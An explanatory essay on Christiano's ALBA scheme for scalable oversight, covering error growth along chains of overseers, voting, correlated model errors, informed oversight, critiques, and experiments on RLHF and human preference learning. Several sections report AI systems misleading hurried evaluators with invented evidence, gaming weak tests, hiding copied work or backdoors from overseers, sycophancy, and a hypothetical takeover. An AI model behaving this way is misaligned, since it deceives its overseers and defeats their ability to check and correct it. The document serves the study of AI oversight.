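Christiano pointed out that training on rewards, unlike imitation, automatically removes some errors. Suppose an overseer gives good decisions a reward of 1 and bad ones a reward of 0, but swaps the two in a random 1% of cases. Good decisions then earn 0.99 on average and bad ones 0.01, so a learner that maximises its average reward still chooses the good decision every time. Training on rewards doesn't remove an error that the overseer repeats whenever the same kind of situation comes up, because the bad decision then reliably earns a high reward. The learner may even steer towards such situations.

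In that case the bound is too optimistic. It is also too optimistic if B1's questions are unusual, because d is an average over A1's training questions, and A1 may do much worse on others.

### Confident mistakes

Active learning rarely requests labels for confident mistakes, so these mistakes pass to the next learner unexamined. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides data on how often a whole panel of models is confidently wrong. Nine language models from seven families judged, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them.

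A system that asked people to label only the pairs on which the models disagreed would request 681 labels and still keep those 29 errors, 2.9% of all pairs. If an overseer relied on 20 answers with that error rate, the upper bound on its own error rate would be 58%. Some of the 29 may not be plain mistakes, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

Adding some random checks would find common confident errors, but hardly ever the rare ones that matter in a long chain. For example, 500 random labels have a 0.05% chance of including a one-in-a-million failure.

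Christiano proposed searching for such failures from the top of the chain down, because a mistake that is very rare in A1 can be common in the systems built on it. In the example above, if B4 is wrong in 16% of cases, a person checking its verdicts will find a bad one after about six on average. At least one of the 20 answers from A4 behind that verdict is bad. A4 learned to answer that way from B3, so the person next runs B3 on the question A4 answered badly and checks the 20 answers B3 gets from A3, and so on down to A1. After about 80 such checks, the person can label the question that A1 gets wrong. Finding one by sampling A1's questions at random would take about a million labels.

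It is hard to notice that B4's verdict was wrong, because B4 is supposed to be the most capable judge in the chain and a person may find its bad verdicts convincing. I expect the search to work best for failures with obvious consequences, such as a phone cancelling an appointment that nobody wanted cancelled.

### Three copies and a vote

Christiano also proposed to make each system more reliable before building on it, which he called reliability amplification. The simplest way is to let three copies answer every question and take the majority answer. Suppose each copy errs independently with probability p. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies err, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. Added together:

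error rate of the majority = 3p² − 2p³

If three copies err independently, a majority vote cuts an error rate of 1% to about 0.03%. To stop errors from growing along the chain, the vote has to remove at least as much error as the consultations add. Suppose three copies of B1 vote on the verdict, and each relies on k = 20 consultations that are each wrong with probability p. Each copy then errs with a probability of up to 20p, and the majority with a probability of up to about 3(20p)², or 1,200p². This is less than p only if p is below about 1 in 1,200. An initial error rate of 1 in 10,000 falls to 1 in 83,000 after one level and to about 1 in 6 million after two. An initial rate of 1 in 500 (0.2%) can rise to 0.5%, then 2.5%, then 49%.

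Voting on every consultation is better. The majority answer to each of the 20 questions then errs with probability 3p², and B1 errs with probability up to 60p², which is less than p when p is below about 1 in 60. Both arrangements make 60 calls to A1, but voting on every consultation tolerates an error rate twenty times higher. Christiano's code for ALBA also takes the vote at this point, before it combines the fast learner's answers.

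Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far voting on every step can go. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would be expected to fail after about 100. Their system, MAKER, handled each move separately and kept asking a language model for it until one answer was m votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong answer, the right one wins with this probability:

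p^m / (p^m + (1 − p)^m)

For p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the formula gives a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without an error. A lead of four votes raises this to 99% and requires little more than four calls per move. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

The method requires that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Meyerson and colleagues also chose a task in which identical answers are easy to recognise and the division into steps is known in advance. A phone assistant doesn't have these advantages, since there may be dozens of acceptable ways to word a reminder. Christiano considered a system that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. Three copies of it will rarely give the same answer, and if they can't recognise one another's good answers, voting can't reduce the error rate below 1%.

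In his version, the copies therefore talk first. Each then proposes an action and approves as many proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. For a longer task, the copies also need a shared plan so that the others can continue if the winning copy fails halfway through. They should also have similar abilities, or one very capable copy with bad intentions could outwit the other two.

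Choosing between proposals is itself a judgement that can go wrong. The mathematician John von Neumann met the same problem in computing with unreliable components. Evans and Schulman explain in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (2003) that if the voting step fails with a probability of one in six or more, the result is less reliable than a single copy, for any copy that is right more than half the time. Even if the voting step fails only 1% of the time, copies that err 5% of the time produce a result that errs 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% under perfect voting, and the next level of the chain then multiplies the remaining error.

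Discussion and voting also take time away from the task, so they lower capacity. In the earlier example, working slowly added 4 to a learner's capacity and training removed 1. Suppose one round of voting cuts errors tenfold and lowers capacity by 1. Offsetting a twentyfold increase in errors then takes an average of 1.3 rounds per level, which leaves a net gain of 1.7 per level. Christiano thought a net gain was plausible, but by no means certain.

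### Copies that make the same mistake

Voting protects against random failures. Christiano, in *universality and security amplification*, compares these to a person having a destructive impulse on one day in a million. Two members of a large group are very unlikely to have that impulse on the same day. He calls the problem of situations that cause failures security amplification, and it is separate because the same situation can make every copy fail at once.

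The same average error rate can come from errors spread evenly across questions or concentrated on a few difficult ones. Suppose a model never errs on 90% of questions and errs 60% of the time on the rest, so its average error rate is 6%. If errors were equally likely on every question, a majority vote of three copies would be wrong only 1% of the time. But on the difficult questions the majority is wrong 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single copy, and the overall error rate rises to 6.5%.

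Majority voting does not always correct a model's errors. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models that check mathematical solutions step by step. On one measure, with altered problems, majority voting lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score from 76.3% to 32.0%. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models vote on behalf of individual people, five times for each person. Claude gave the same vote all five times for more than 99% of people, so repeating the vote had almost no chance of correcting an error.

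An obvious remedy is to use different models. Whether it works depends on how similar their mistakes are, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to measure. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The measure compares this with how often they actually match:

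similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Zero means they match no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always match. The full measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the models' probabilities.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and its cause remains unclear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among more accurate models, and among those that share a developer or architecture.

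Similarity affects judging as well as voting. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. In a chain, an overseer may approve of mistakes that it would have made itself.

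Researchers have trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. The stronger models improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the weaker models' mistakes. This seems bad for a long chain, because each learner imitates its predecessor's judgement, so their mistakes will probably become more alike.

Kohli expresses the loss from shared errors as a number of effective votes. If n judges vote and the average correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, then:

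effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which gave them about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and its best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges would have reached about 94%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested the majority formula directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, so a majority of independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. The actual majority was right 93.3% of the time, and all three models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Voting reduced the error rate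 from 8% to 6.7%, and if it did no better at each level of a chain, it would lower the growth factor only from 20 to about 17. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time and the average judge 71%.

Using models from different companies made little difference in this experiment. Adding weaker models did make the panel's errors less similar, but the larger panel was right on only 91.5% of the first set of comparisons. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem with 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer.

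*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more optimistic. It reports that agreement between independently trained models can identify correct solutions better than a model trained specifically to score reasoning steps, but in its analysis, too, this depends critically on the models' errors being only weakly correlated. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges against a small set of trusted labels, about 100 in their experiments, to see whether this condition holds. I think this is a good use for scarce human labels in a chain, as long as some go to cases where all the judges agree. Another remedy is to discard a teacher's least reliable labels before its successor trains on them, which has had some success in chains of language models.

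### Many small steps or a few large ones

A chain can reach the same final capability in many small steps or a few large ones. Smaller steps make the overseer's task easier, but each extra step gives errors another chance to grow. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models this choice by treating each step as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to evade it. If the overseer wins, the stronger system counts as trustworthy and oversees the next one. A single defeat ruins the chain, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the overseer's chances of winning at each step.

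They rate both sides on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Let G be the gap in general capability between the first overseer and the final system, and n the number of equal steps. Let a be the lead that an overseer has over an opponent of the same general capability, for instance because catching a trick is easier than hiding one. In the simplest version of the model, both sides become better at the contest at the same rate as their general capability rises. Then:

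chance of success = (1 + 10^((G/n − a)/400))^(−n)

Suppose the gap is 1,000 points and the overseer's lead is 600. The formula gives a 9% chance of success with one step, 41% with two, 62% with five or six, and 44% with twenty. Very small steps do worse because even a tiny step has a 3% risk of failure, and the risks add up. When the overseer's lead is very large, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of the gap.

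If the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable system, splitting the capability gap into more steps lowers the chance of success. With a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that adding steps also hurts wherever the overseen system has the advantage at equal capability. In ALBA, the overseer's advantage would have to come from working slowly.

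To estimate realistic values, the researchers had language models play four games against each other. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them, and in Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. Wargames is a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from the company that built it. For a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

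The best number of steps also depended on the game. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from greater capability than their opponents did, so more steps were better when the gap was larger. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more, and two steps were best for a range of gaps, beyond which a single step was best again.

These percentages are rough extrapolations. The strongest and weakest models in the experiments were only 274 points apart, and the researchers played single contests and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. The true chance of success is higher than the product if the same rare situation makes every overseer fail, because the failures then coincide, and lower if a slightly flawed overseer makes its successor worse. The games also involved no training, whereas an overseer in Christiano's chain shapes the next learner's behaviour with its rewards.

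## Whether the later judgements are still the human's

Counting errors requires correct answers to compare the verdicts with. For A1, the correct answer is what the person says. A few generations later, the cases may be too hard for anyone to judge alone, and then it is unclear what a verdict must agree with to still count as the human's.

### Verdicts and intentions

Suppose a phone moves its owner's dentist appointment because it predicts from his messages that his daughter's school will need him that afternoon. One way to assess the decision is by the owner's present verdict, meaning what he says now, when he has just found the appointment gone. He says it was a bad decision.

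Another way is by his considered verdict, what he would say after long reflection with plenty of help. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* lists powerful computers, many assistants, very long periods of time and the benefit of hindsight among the resources such a rating may assume. Much of this help is hypothetical, so the system must predict what the person would conclude with it. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates the idea with AlphaZero, a chess program that, like AlphaGo Zero, combines quick suggestions with a longer search. The move found by the search corresponds to the considered verdict. It is still only a verdict on the next move, just as the owner's is about one appointment and not about what he wants from life.

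One can also ask whether the phone is trying to help its owner. The answer can differ from both the present verdict and the verdict after long reflection. If the phone was trying to help but misread the messages, it would get a bad verdict even after long reflection. It may also get a good present verdict without trying to help at all, because it has learned to announce its decisions in a flattering way.

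ALBA is supposed to keep each system "aligned at capacity c". Christiano explained this in terms of intention: the system tries, with competence c, to do what people want on every input, including unusual ones. He admitted that the concept was still very informal. Training, however, uses only scores, which at the first level are a person's present verdicts. The scheme therefore depends on the oversight lemma, the claim that scores from an aligned and more capable overseer produce a learner with the right intention.

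### The flaw that scores well

A more capable overseer would usually recognise a bad action if the learner acted at random, but the learner looks for the action with the highest score. Suppose one possible action in 1,000 has a flaw that the overseer would miss and that makes the action look better than any sound one. A learner that compares ten actions will choose a flawed one about 1% of the time. With 1,000 actions, this rises to 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. A learner that searches harder is therefore more likely to choose an action that the overseer misjudges, even though the overseer's judgement has not got worse.

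Preventing this is the problem Christiano called "informed oversight". It is difficult because hiding a flaw can take much less work than finding it. For example, a learner asked to write a short original text might have access to an archive of a million texts. It can copy one and change a few words, which takes a single lookup. If the changes defeat any quicker search, an overseer that does not know the source has to compare the text with the archive entry by entry. With 1,000 comparisons, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the source.

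Suppose an original text earns a reward of 0.6, an undetected copy 0.9 and a detected copy 0. Copying earns 0.899 on average, so the learner copies. With these rewards, copying remains the better choice until the overseer detects a third of the copies, which takes about 333,000 comparisons. A penalty of 300 for each detected copy would also make copying earn less than original work. But if the overseer mistook one original text in 1,000 for a copy, the penalty would lower the average reward for original work by the same amount, and the learner would copy again.

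One remedy is a much more capable overseer, but this slows the chain down. In the earlier illustration, working slowly raised A1's capacity from 8 to 12, which allowed A2 a capacity of 11. If safe oversight needs a lead of 3 instead of 1, A2's capacity can be only 9. If it needs a lead of 4, A2 can be no stronger than A1, and the chain stops.

The other remedy is to give the overseer access to the learner's reasoning. In the archive example, an overseer that sees which entry the learner looked up needs only one comparison. Christiano suggested letting the learner share its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with a second model that explains its decisions. Somebody has to judge the explanation too. If admitting to copying lowers the score and the overseer can't check the explanation, training will favour explanations that leave the copying out.

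In 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, listed possible deal-breakers, including that informed oversight might be impossible even if working slowly makes systems more capable. He thought this most likely when the overseer has to determine which behaviour would be catastrophic.

### Aligned in which situations?

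Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argued that "aligned" has no meaning separate from capacity. His argument uses a reward function r that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people have thought of. At best, he argued, the rewards used along the chain approach r. Eventually some learner An becomes powerful enough to take control, pushes the world into circumstances for which r was never meant, and maximises r there, probably with disastrous results. Its overseer, B(n−1), agrees with this because it has the same objective. Since no goal changed, one could say that alignment failed at An, at A1 or with the human at the start.

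Christiano replied that a system doing its best to help would not act like this. If people can see that maximising r would make them lose control of their situation, a system that maximises it anyway is not trying to do what they want. A system does not need a full account of human values to try to help. Christiano said he could try his best to help someone, even an alien, without knowing what they really wanted.

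Another reply was that ALBA trains each learner to maximise only its next reward, not the sum of all future rewards, so any long-term planning has to come from the overseer's scores. If r is not sensible in extraordinary circumstances, the learner should be incompetent in them, and therefore less likely to take over the world.

Christiano's reply shows that alignment means something apart from capacity, since a weak assistant and a strong one can both be trying to help. But it does not show that training produces an assistant that tries to help. A system that maximises r may earn the same rewards in ordinary circumstances as one that tries to help, so we cannot tell from the rewards which one we have. When Christiano acknowledged that a learner may generalise catastrophically to new situations, Armstrong answered that this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano rightly regards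 this as a separate problem, since a learner could generalise badly even from a perfect reward function, but the chain still needs a solution to it at every level.

### Plausible, but hard to prove

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, objected in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* that ALBA is hard to analyse formally. To show that working slowly preserves alignment, one would have to model a person as a reasoner with limited computing power. According to Taylor, no model of such reasoners yet showed that a scheme like this would work, and showing that people fit the model would be a further challenge. She also saw a mismatch within the scheme, because ALBA aligns systems that learn from feedback, but feedback does not fully explain how people deliberate. The case for ALBA therefore rests on several individually plausible claims, and Taylor argued that plausible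 claims are hard to act on because they rarely come with a model strong enough to prove anything.

Christiano expected that one could analyse the scheme without a theory of limited reasoners, by looking at how strongly each part optimises and what it optimises for. He was aiming for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, with very good evidence for each, and did not expect a formal proof.

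A reader doubted that anyone could show that a machine's slow deliberation reaches the conclusions people would reach under ideal conditions, because nobody knows what those conclusions are on philosophical questions. Christiano answered that an aligned system does not have to share people's considered preferences, but it must be competent and help people stay in control while they reflect however they like. The reader replied that a system that can't work out someone's considered values is incompetent in a way that may matter elsewhere too.

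Christiano then gave the example of a toaster. A person can watch an engineer build one, check that it toasts, and use it without any theory of toaster design. The reader answered that it is easy to show that a toaster does not influence its owner's reasoning. A trained neural network is opaque, so the same check is much harder.

Christiano makes the goal easier to reach by no longer requiring the considered verdict. Experiments can measure competence, but Taylor's objection still holds for the other half of the goal, because someone has to show that the deliberation does not optimise for something harmful. Christiano said that this property is hard to formalise. He thought it looked easier than proving the reasoning correct, but that is not evidence that the deliberation has the property.

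### Good parts and imperfect copies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the later form of the scheme in 2018. He pointed out that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. A crowd of kind people could carry out a computer program by hand, one step each, and their kindness would not affect the result if none of them understood the program. He imagined, as a test case, people who know only arithmetic and work for one day each. He could not see how such a group could invent an advanced method of training neural networks, except by blindly executing a program that carried out the reasoning.

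Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. In his view, misalignment arises when something in the system optimises for the wrong thing. He planned to start with weak systems that don't do this, combine them without introducing the problem, and repeat. He thought the real disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be divided, and he proposed to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

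One of the winning entries for his prize makes the second step of this plan look harder. Eric Langlois observed that copies that pass messages to one another can probably carry out any computation. A hostile input could then act as a program that the copies execute piece by piece, even though each copy sees only a harmless fragment. Smaller fragments protect individual copies from manipulation, but make it harder for any copy to notice what the whole system is doing.

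Yudkowsky's other main objection was that if the test is whether people can tell the copy from the original, an imperfect copy may have any bad quality that people cannot detect. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would have exactly that person's good qualities and no hidden ones, which is why he found the idea exciting. A copy whose only flaw was slightly lower intelligence would also be fairly safe. He compared the problem of hidden flaws to asking for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It is easy to check that the program solves them, but much harder to check that it does not also use the computer's memory to send out radio signals.

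Christiano did not think perfect imitation was realistic either. He relied instead on informed oversight and on a search for situations in which a learner would fail badly. With both in place, he expected imperfect copies to make many mistakes and so be less competent, but not to start working against people.

The reply about parts and wholes is logically sound, because it adds the premise that Yudkowsky found missing. But Christiano did not say how to verify that premise, and Langlois's example gives a specific reason to doubt it. The reply about imperfect copies depends on how well informed oversight works. Christiano acknowledged this when he told Yudkowsky that a proof that informed oversight is impossible would largely convince him that his own approach was doomed.

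### Whether more time brings new understanding

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI systems that work like the brain, accepts part of Christiano's idea and rejects the rest. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (March 2026), he defends the aim of building systems that do only what their overseer would approve of. A system that seeks the overseer's future approval can get it by deceiving him. If the system instead rates each plan by what the overseer would think of it now, a plan to deceive him scores badly. Byrnes takes this point from Abram Demski and adds that someone who is proud of being honest may likewise reject a lie because a person he admires would be appalled by it, even if that person would never find out.

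A learned substitute for the overseer has to inspect most of the plans, and Byrnes asks what happens when its opinion differs from the real person's. He also doubts that it could assess a plan based on scientific concepts the person has never heard of. ALBA is meant to solve both problems by building a more capable overseer at each level, but Byrnes does not believe this would work.

Byrnes gives the main reason in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. Once training ends, a language model's weights no longer change, and he argues that notes and extra time can't replace the learning that changes them. He imagines a model trained on data with all linear algebra removed, then given a textbook on the subject and unlimited room for notes. He predicts it could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the book, because each time it reads its notes, it has to make sense of the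 whole subject from scratch. A person would need weeks or months to learn the subject, but her brain would change as she studied. If Byrnes is right, B1 could not judge an action that makes sense only in terms of concepts A1 lacks, because B1 is just A1 with more time and memory.

One reader replied that a model's notes become part of its input, so later steps can build on earlier ones, and that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations it can easily use. Byrnes answered that the textbook already contains good explanations, and he says nobody has run the experiment. Another reader pointed out that GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open problem in mathematics. Such models are therefore unlikely to have a low limit on what they can do, but an open problem may be solvable with existing concepts.

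ALBA also weakens Byrnes's objection by training a new learner, with new weights, at every level. His argument is about a single model with fixed weights, and he leaves open whether repeated retraining could work. B1 only has to get slightly beyond what A1 understands, rather than master a new science with its notes, but if it doesn't get that far, A2 will have nothing new to learn.

### Approval for wrong answers

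Experiments can measure whether people's present verdicts move away from their considered ones when a model is trained for approval, though they can't observe a system's intention. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a language model on a reward model of human judgement.

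In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The answer counted as correct was the one chosen by three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit, so it was close to a considered judgement. The evaluators gave their present judgement, with only three minutes to decide. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. A program counted as correct if it passed all of about 34 tests.

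The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using one reward model trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and another trained on careful judgements of arguments in this task. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators usually tried only two or three simple tests. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

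| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models won more approval in all three cases but hardly became more accurate. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. Reduced effort does not explain the errors, because evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests for them.

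The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading it. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

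When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning as such, caused the effect.

The experiment does not refute the oversight lemma, because its evaluators were not more capable than the task required. Three minutes is too short to read such a passage carefully. The models were also small, with seven billion weights each. But the experiment does show that a learner can find an overseer's weaknesses without anyone intending it, and that the reward model passes these weaknesses on. The task-specific reward model had learned from people who judged without time pressure, and the model trained with it still misled evaluators who were in a hurry.

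The researchers also tried a simple way to access the learner's reasoning. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier probe had detected the faulty programs of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but a similar one did little better than chance on the wrong programs of the model trained for approval. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cautions that such a result shows only that the probe failed to transfer from one task to another. The model may still represent the difference between correct and wrong programs internally.

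That study is about invented references, which matter for a scheme that saves on labels. An answer with an invented reference earns the same reward as one with a real reference unless somebody looks up the source, and training usually leaves out this check because it takes a lot of work. Active learning may also fail to select these answers for labelling, because a well-formed reference can make the reward model more confident.

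Other recent work studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that earlier research found people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how a reward model can learn from such preferences to reward agreement, and how training then amplifies this bias. Its experiments measured how strongly rewards favour agreement across several models and datasets, and this measure predicted the direction in which the models' behaviour changed.

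A small bias in people's choices can have a large effect on the trained model. RLHF commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With this penalty, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and a smaller β means a weaker penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose people choose an agreeable wrong answer over a correct one 62% of the time, which is a reward difference of 0.5 in the Bradley-Terry model. If the original model gave the agreeable answer 10% of the time, ideal training raises this to 45% with β = 0.25 and to 94% with β = 0.1.

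Sycophancy also makes it harder for people to correct a model by questioning it. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, although the question contains no information about the answer. The proposed explanation is that models have learned to treat a human challenge as a sign that they were wrong, but the researchers could not look inside the models to confirm this.

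Giving way to an argument is not always harmful, since the first answer may have been wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore distinguishes regressive sycophancy, changing a right answer to a wrong one, from progressive sycophancy, changing a wrong answer to a right one. Its tests use convincing but fabricated arguments in both cases, so even a change to the right answer is not a response to real evidence.

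The harm from this kind of deference depends on how accurate the model already is. Suppose a person challenges every answer a model gives to 100 two-option questions, and the model switches its answer 10% of the time. If 70 of its answers were right, on average it loses seven correct answers and gains three. If 95 were right, it loses 9.5 and gains 0.5. A chain is supposed to produce learners that judge better than the people who started it, and for such learners this deference mostly replaces correct verdicts with wrong ones.

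## Atari games and simulated robots, 2017: asking where the models disagree

Some behaviour is easy to judge however capable the learner becomes. Anyone who watches two short clips of a simulated robot can see in which one it runs faster. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used such tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the first large test of the part of Christiano's idea meant to save labels. They trained every learner directly on people's judgements instead of using a chain of successively stronger learners, so the experiment mainly shows how few labels a learner needs when its overseer can judge its behaviour.

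### From clips to rewards

Eight of the tasks took place in a physics simulator, where the learner controlled the joints of a robot, and seven were Atari video games. The researchers removed anything that could give the goal away. For example, they blacked out the score on the screen and no longer ended an episode when a robot fell over. Four processes then ran side by side:

1. The learner acts and trains on the rewards that the reward model predicts.
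2. An algorithm selects pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the learner's latest behaviour.
3. A person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says that they can't tell. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the algorithm discards the pairs that the person can't compare.
4. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit the answers so far.

The reward model assigns a reward to every moment of both clips and adds up the rewards for each clip. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts the person's choice from the difference between the two totals. The prediction also includes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the probability of either choice can't exceed 95%, and the penalty for a surprising answer can't exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3. Without this allowance, a single mistake on an obvious pair could badly distort the rewards.

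A quarter of the labels for the robots were collected while the learner still moved at random. The labelling rate then fell gradually, reaching half its initial value after two million steps. In the games, 500 of the 5,500 labels came from the random phase, and the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 so that labels from early, unskilled play did not crowd out newer ones.

### What a few hours of judging achieved

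Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a short description of the task and, for the games, also played for five minutes. They took three to five seconds per comparison, for a total of 30 minutes to five hours per task. In a game, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million steps the learner took.

For comparison, the researchers also trained learners on the true reward and on simulated labels that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward.

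| Task | Labels | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | 700, human | Nearly as good |
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300, simulated | Equal or close |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Up to 5,500, simulated | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Up to 5,500, simulated | Much improved, but never equal |
| Enduro | 5,500, human | Better |

Human labels were usually as useful as simulated ones or slightly less useful. In the games, learners trained on human labels often did about as well as learners trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. An exception was Qbert, where the learner trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

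In Enduro, a racing game, the learner did better with human labels than with the true reward, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game rewards only overtaking. Rewarding apparent progress can also backfire. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) found that people favoured clips in which the learner seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The learner then got stuck repeating these movements, because they earned rewards without producing further progress.

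The method can also teach behaviour for which nobody has written a reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The clips the person compared add up to about 45 minutes, or 1% of that. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, but the backflips it produced looked less elegant.

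Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 per game, and that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. One comparison therefore cost as much as roughly 14,000 steps of training. Christiano's earlier rule was that judging should cost about as much as learning, which would mean spending $25 on around 3,500 comparisons per game, somewhat fewer than the learner got. Halving the 5,000 labels would lower the total cost by only 30%, which is why the researchers saw diminishing returns in reducing the number further. That conclusion depends on labels being very cheap. If each comparison took an hour instead of a few seconds, 5,000 would cost about $36,000, and halving their number would nearly halve the total cost.

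### Choosing by disagreement

Most of this saving came from the reward model, which supplied rewards for the more than 99% of behaviour that nobody judged. Choosing which pairs to show people was supposed to increase the saving. The reward model was an ensemble of three neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. For every pair shown to a person, the algorithm drew about ten candidate pairs, had each network predict the person's choice, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

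To test this rule, Christiano and colleagues replaced it with random selection and left the rest of the method unchanged. They used simulated labels, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, and averaged the results over three to five runs. In some tasks, the learner did worse with questions chosen by the rule than with random ones.

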